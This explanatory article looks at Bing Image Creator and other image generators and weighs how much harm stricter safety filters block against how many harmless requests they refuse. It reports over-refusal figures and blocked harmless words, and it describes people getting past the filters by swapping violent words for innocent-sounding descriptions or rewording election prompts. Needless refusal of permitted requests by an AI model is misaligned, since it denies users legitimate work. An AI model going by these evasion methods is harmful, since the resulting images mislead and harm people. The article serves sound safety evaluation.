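The cat in boots probably needs a different explanation. Leu and colleagues also tested their classifiers on 11,685 pictures without people, and the one most like OpenAI's flagged only one picture. Another, which compares images with a secret list of 17 forbidden concepts, flagged 131, and in the tests on photos of people it made mistakes with sausages, bananas and doughnuts. A filter for sexual content could conceivably make a similar mistake about a cat, but a filter for violence seems at least as likely to have blocked the picture, because DALL-E 3 might have given a cat dressed as a cowboy a gun.

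## Did stricter filtering work, and does it always cost harmless requests?

Stricter filtering blocked some offensive prompts, but people kept making violent and hateful pictures with Bing for months, and Bing kept refusing harmless requests. Making a given filter stricter usually blocks more harmless requests, but how many depends on the filter. Later tests of DALL-E 3 and its rivals found that a better filter can let through fewer harmful requests and also block fewer harmless ones.

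### Harmful pictures after October

Kaplan (2023) reported for Media Matters on 10 November that 4chan users had used Bing to make Nazi imagery and propaganda about the conflict in Israel and Gaza. Kaplan found hundreds of posts linking to the tool. They had over 100,000 replies in total, many containing what appeared to be an AI image. Some of those replies may date from before the filters were tightened, so the total doesn't show how much difference the change made.

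A better documented case appeared in late December, when the columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported in The Washington Post's *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023) that Bing was producing realistic pictures of politicians and members of ethnic minorities with gruesome injuries. Josh McDuffie, a Canadian who makes provocative AI art, had found in October that he could get such pictures by replacing violent words with innocent-sounding descriptions, much as the makers of the cartoon pictures had done.

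McDuffie reported the prompt twice to a Microsoft programme that pays people for finding flaws in Bing's AI features, and Microsoft rejected it both times. It also rejected Fowler's report, and a week after using Bing's form for reporting harmful pictures, Fowler had received no answer. After Fowler contacted the company's communications chief, Microsoft acknowledged that "there is more we could have done". On 5 December it said it had stopped the prompt from working and would catch similar ones. The original wording did stop working, but a version with a few words changed still produced pictures of injured people, with less blood than before. The image filter caught only some of these pictures.

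Fowler also tried the prompt on half a dozen competing products, and all but one refused it. OpenAI's version of DALL-E 3 blocked it too, which suggests that Microsoft's filters, rather than the model, were at fault. The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, because McDuffie had experimented with the wording until it got past Bing's filters, and a prompt developed on ChatGPT might have been blocked by Bing.

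Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, also thought OpenAI's safeguards were better. On 6 March 2024, he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, the new name for Bing Image Creator. According to *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024), Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer. One of his main concerns was that it added harmful content to images when the request was harmless. For example, a request for a road accident might produce a picture that included a sexualised woman. Jones said ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of these problems.

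A stricter image filter can only replace such a picture with a baffling refusal, but a model that didn't add the woman would avoid both the picture and the refusal.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tested four image generators with 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election. Its researchers tried a plain request first and then reworded it to get around the filters. Image Creator produced no misleading pictures of the candidates, but it produced misleading pictures in response to 15 of the 20 prompts about voting, the worst result of the four. ChatGPT Plus did the same on the candidates and produced misleading pictures for 11 of the voting prompts.

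Candidates are easier to block than voting scenes because they have names. Bing had been refusing prompts that named Donald Trump or Joe Biden since at least September 2023, including harmless ones. Ballot boxes and polling stations have no names to block, and a teacher or a newspaper might have a good reason to want a picture of them. If Bing had refused all 20 voting prompts, it would probably have refused some legitimate requests as well.

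### Blocking one word at a time

Microsoft often responded to bad publicity by blocking particular words. In November 2023, people made posters for imaginary Disney-Pixar films starring their dogs, many with a convincing Disney logo. Microsoft then blocked the word "Disney", according to PetaPixel's *Microsoft AI Image Generator Blocks ‘Disney’ After Viral Movie Poster Trend* (2023). The press reports collected in the OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* date from 17 to 20 November.

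Bing's block on the word "Disney" inconvenienced dog owners for a few days and didn't protect the logo. 404 Media's *Bing Generates Disney Logos, Definitely Won’t Incur Disney’s Wrath* cites a Financial Times report that Disney had raised copyright concerns, and that Bing later accepted the word but no longer drew the logo accurately. When 404 Media's reporter tried "Disney" on the Monday morning, Bing refused it, but the reporter got a slightly blurry logo by describing the studio without naming it. A few minutes later, Bing accepted "Disney logo" and produced perfect logos every time.

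The same thing happened after Jones's complaint. The tool began refusing "pro-choice", "pro-life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis, according to CNBC, which had published Jones's findings. Those terms had reportedly led to some of the offensive pictures, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Nover's *Troubling images plague Microsoft’s Copilot* mentions demons and monsters appearing alongside abortion-rights terminology.

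None of the three terms is offensive in itself, but the model had drawn something offensive in response to them. Microsoft then blocked the terms for everyone, including campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reported that a simple request for a picture of a "pro choice person" failed. The refusal included a notice that safe content can be blocked by mistake, which Bing users had also seen in October 2023.

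CNBC could still generate images of car accidents with pools of blood and mutilated faces. Bing refused when Windows Central's writer typed "automobile accident", but produced several pictures when the writer asked for the same thing as a full question. The filter could therefore block harmless requests and allow gory images on the same subject, depending on the phrasing.

### Was the caution reasonable?

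Before the October misuse, Microsoft defended its filtering by saying it was taking a measured approach and would tune the filters as feedback on the preview came in. There is a good case for starting strict and relaxing the rules as the company learns more. A mistaken refusal usually wastes a minute or two of someone's time, while a realistic fake of a politician can mislead many people. A company also can't predict every abuse. Nover argues that the worst ones are discovered only when people try them, which leads to stricter policies and then to new attempts to get around them.

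User feedback only helps if the company acts on it, and Microsoft was slow to do so. McDuffie and Fowler spent weeks trying to report a serious failure through the official channels. Bing was still giving content warnings for the harmless prompt "short black hair" more than a year after the October complaints. It also continued to produce violent pictures despite the stricter filtering.

Windows Central took a middle position. Endicott accepted that such a tool needs some control, particularly to prevent illegal content and convincing misinformation, but thought most people would say Bing had gone "a bit too far". According to PetaPixel, Corden told readers much the same and cited the refusal of "truly innocuous prompts". The October examples support them, but the filter was also too weak in places, and simply loosening it would probably have let through more of the pictures that Fowler found.

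In *Images that Bing Image Creator won't create*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, technology law writer Stewart Baker tried to explain why filters overreach. Baker had used Bing to make a cartoon about social media companies suppressing their users' speech. It showed a man with a loudspeaker among seated people with gags or tape over their mouths. After dozens of edits, Baker published a version that was good enough. Baker ran the prompt again the next day, hoping for a better picture, but Bing refused. Baker experimented with the prompt and traced the refusal to the gags.

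Baker argues that companies begin with broad rules, written to satisfy their critics. Engineers then have to guarantee that nothing breaks the rules, so they write code that rejects anything that might. The code ends up blocking more than the rules prohibit, and many acceptable requests fail.

The part about code fits the evidence well. Microsoft had said in March 2023 that it would block prompts that could lead to a potentially harmful picture, and gags do appear in pictures of kidnapping and sexual violence. A change to the filter also explains the overnight refusal better than chance does, because Baker could trace the refusal to one phrase. Baker's explanation of the rules is weaker, because Baker blamed "left-leaning critics of Silicon Valley", but Microsoft blocked "pro-life" and "pro-choice" together, and blocked "Disney" after a film company complained.

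Baker also thought that AI safety limits would almost certainly develop this way. Whether they do depends partly on whether a filter can become safer without refusing more harmless requests, which researchers have since tested.

### What a stricter setting costs

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors on the same systems. The researchers used a Google language model to write harmless image prompts that look risky, such as one for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the game Minecraft. The same model removed any harmful prompts, and the researchers checked samples by hand. They then kept the 4,600 prompts that another AI model, Chameleon, tended to refuse. These fell into nine categories, including violence, privacy and copyright.

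They used 1,800 of these for the main test and had the Google model turn them into harmful versions, 1,785 of which they kept. For a harmful prompt, a system passed if it refused or if it drew a picture that at least two of three AI judges considered harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, web version | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
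| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3, API version | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

DALL-E 3 had a web version, which ran inside ChatGPT, and an API version for software developers. The web version handled 15 percentage points more of the harmful prompts safely, but it also refused 33 points more of the harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect that both versions had the same filters and that OpenAI chose stricter settings for the general public. They checked the web version by hand on a smaller sample of 100 prompts per category.

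Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and refusals of harmless prompts, where 1 would mean both measures rank the results in the same order. They seem to have calculated this from results for separate types of harm. Ranking the five overall averages in the table gives 0.7, mainly because the API version of DALL-E 3 doesn't fit the pattern.

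That version did better than both Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro on both averages. Some of its advantage could have come from the model, since a harmless picture counts as a safe response even if no filter did anything. But it also refused 57.2 per cent of the harmful prompts outright, compared with 54.6 for FLUX and 48.6 for Imagen. On average, its filters were better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

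The API version did not do better in every category. FLUX handled 97 per cent of the harmful violence prompts safely, against 64 per cent for the API version, but it also refused 86.5 per cent of the harmless ones, against 15 per cent. A company that cared mostly about blocking violent images might still prefer FLUX.

Some refusals seem to have added no safety. In the illegal activities category, the web version of DALL-E 3 refused 74 per cent of the harmless prompts but only 67 per cent of the harmful ones. In one pair of prompts, it refused a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling but allowed a realistic scene of people charting the smuggling routes on a map.

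The researchers also tried rewording harmless prompts to get them accepted. For prompts about illegal activities, this cut the web version's refusal rate from 74 to 3 per cent, but only 44 per cent of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. Rewording may also have changed the meaning of Bing users' prompts. In December 2024, Windows Latest reported that Bing was replacing prompts that hinted at violence with wholesome keywords, and one user would have preferred a refusal.

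The researchers chose prompts that looked risky, so the 51.7 per cent figure doesn't measure how often DALL-E 3 refused ordinary requests, such as one for a cat in boots. They also tested OpenAI's versions of DALL-E 3, not Microsoft's.

### Have newer filters done better?

OpenAI published figures for both errors when it replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with a new image generator in March 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares filtering the prompt and the finished picture alone with a setup in which the chat model could also refuse a request before it reached the filters.

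| Test prompts | Unsafe output, without and with chat refusals | Unnecessary refusals, without and with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|
| From human testers trying to break the rules | 4.5% and 2.9% | 5.9% and 14.4% |
| Generated automatically for the same purpose | 3.1% and 2.5% | 10.1% and 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% and 6.8% | 0.4% and 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, the extra layer cut unsafe output by about a third and more than doubled unnecessary refusals. On prompts based on real-world use, it made little difference to either, and unnecessary refusals were far rarer than on the testers' prompts. Because these rates depend so much on the choice of prompts, comparing the 0.4 per cent with the 10.4 per cent false positive rate of OpenAI's 2023 classifier doesn't measure progress.

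OpenAI also changed what it was trying to block. It had tried to stop DALL-E 3 from drawing any public figure, but it let the new generator draw adult public figures unless the picture broke another rule or the person had opted out. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour described a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm. The change counts against Baker's prediction, although OpenAI kept a broad rule against imitating the style of living artists.

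OpenAI's 2026 system cards measure only unsafe output, but they describe another way to avoid some unnecessary refusals. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode, in which the model tries to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to break the rules, 6.7 per cent of the pictures made in this mode were violations before filtering, compared with 22 per cent in the standard mode. After filtering, about 99 per cent of the results were safe in both modes, but the filters had far fewer violations to catch in thinking mode.

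In September 2026, OpenAI reported that two versions of Images 2.5 let through unsafe pictures for 1.09 and 1.41 per cent of such prompts, compared with 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. But the filters had to block fewer pictures, because the newer models drew safe ones more often.

Current filters still miss many harmful requests when the harm lies in the picture's intended use. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent image generators on 669 requests for things like forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures, which may contain no violence or nudity. The generators refused 2.45 per cent of the requests on average. The strictest, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, refused 5.38 per cent.

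The researchers then tested filters on 500 of the harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones of the same kinds. Existing safety classifiers caught between 1.6 and 44 per cent of the harmful pictures. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, caught 62.6 per cent when given a general safety policy and asked for a single verdict. The researchers then had it check separately for harmful content, whether that content could do real damage, and whether the picture helped it do so. They also had it consider whether the context made the picture harmless. With these questions, it caught 90.8 per cent.

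Neither method wrongly flagged any of the 200 harmless pictures. With a sample that size, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, which would mean many mistakes on a service with millions of users. Even so, Zhu and colleagues caught far more harmful pictures by asking the same model better questions, with no measured increase in false positives.

### What replaced DALL-E 3 at Microsoft

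Bing Image Creator no longer relies on DALL-E 3. In November 2025, Microsoft added its own model, MAI-Image-1, as an alternative to DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o, according to its *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025). Microsoft later said in an undated notice on the tool's website that DALL-E 3 would retire "in the coming weeks". OpenAI scheduled its own withdrawal of the model for 12 May 2026, according to ITdaily's *OpenAI retires AI image model DALL-E*. By about July, Bing Image Creator was "100% in-house by default" and ran on MAI-Image-2.5, according to Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*.

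At least one tester has found overblocking with the new model. The *MAI-Image 2.5 contact sheet* from Nate's Image Model Arena reports that Microsoft's filters blocked 10 of 40 harmless prompts, including a 1950s school dance, a 1980s roller disco and advertisements showing someone eating a burger. Two fashion prompts worked only after the tester replaced the person with a mannequin. The test was small, run by one person, and included several glamour and fashion prompts. The tester also used the model through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where the filter settings may differ from Bing's.

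Microsoft's own documents don't show whether stricter filtering worked or whether it always blocks harmless requests. The *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026), published in September for the next version, says that filters check both prompts and pictures, and that safety was "broadly consistent" with the previous model. It doesn't give figures for how many harmful pictures the filters missed or how many harmless requests they refused.
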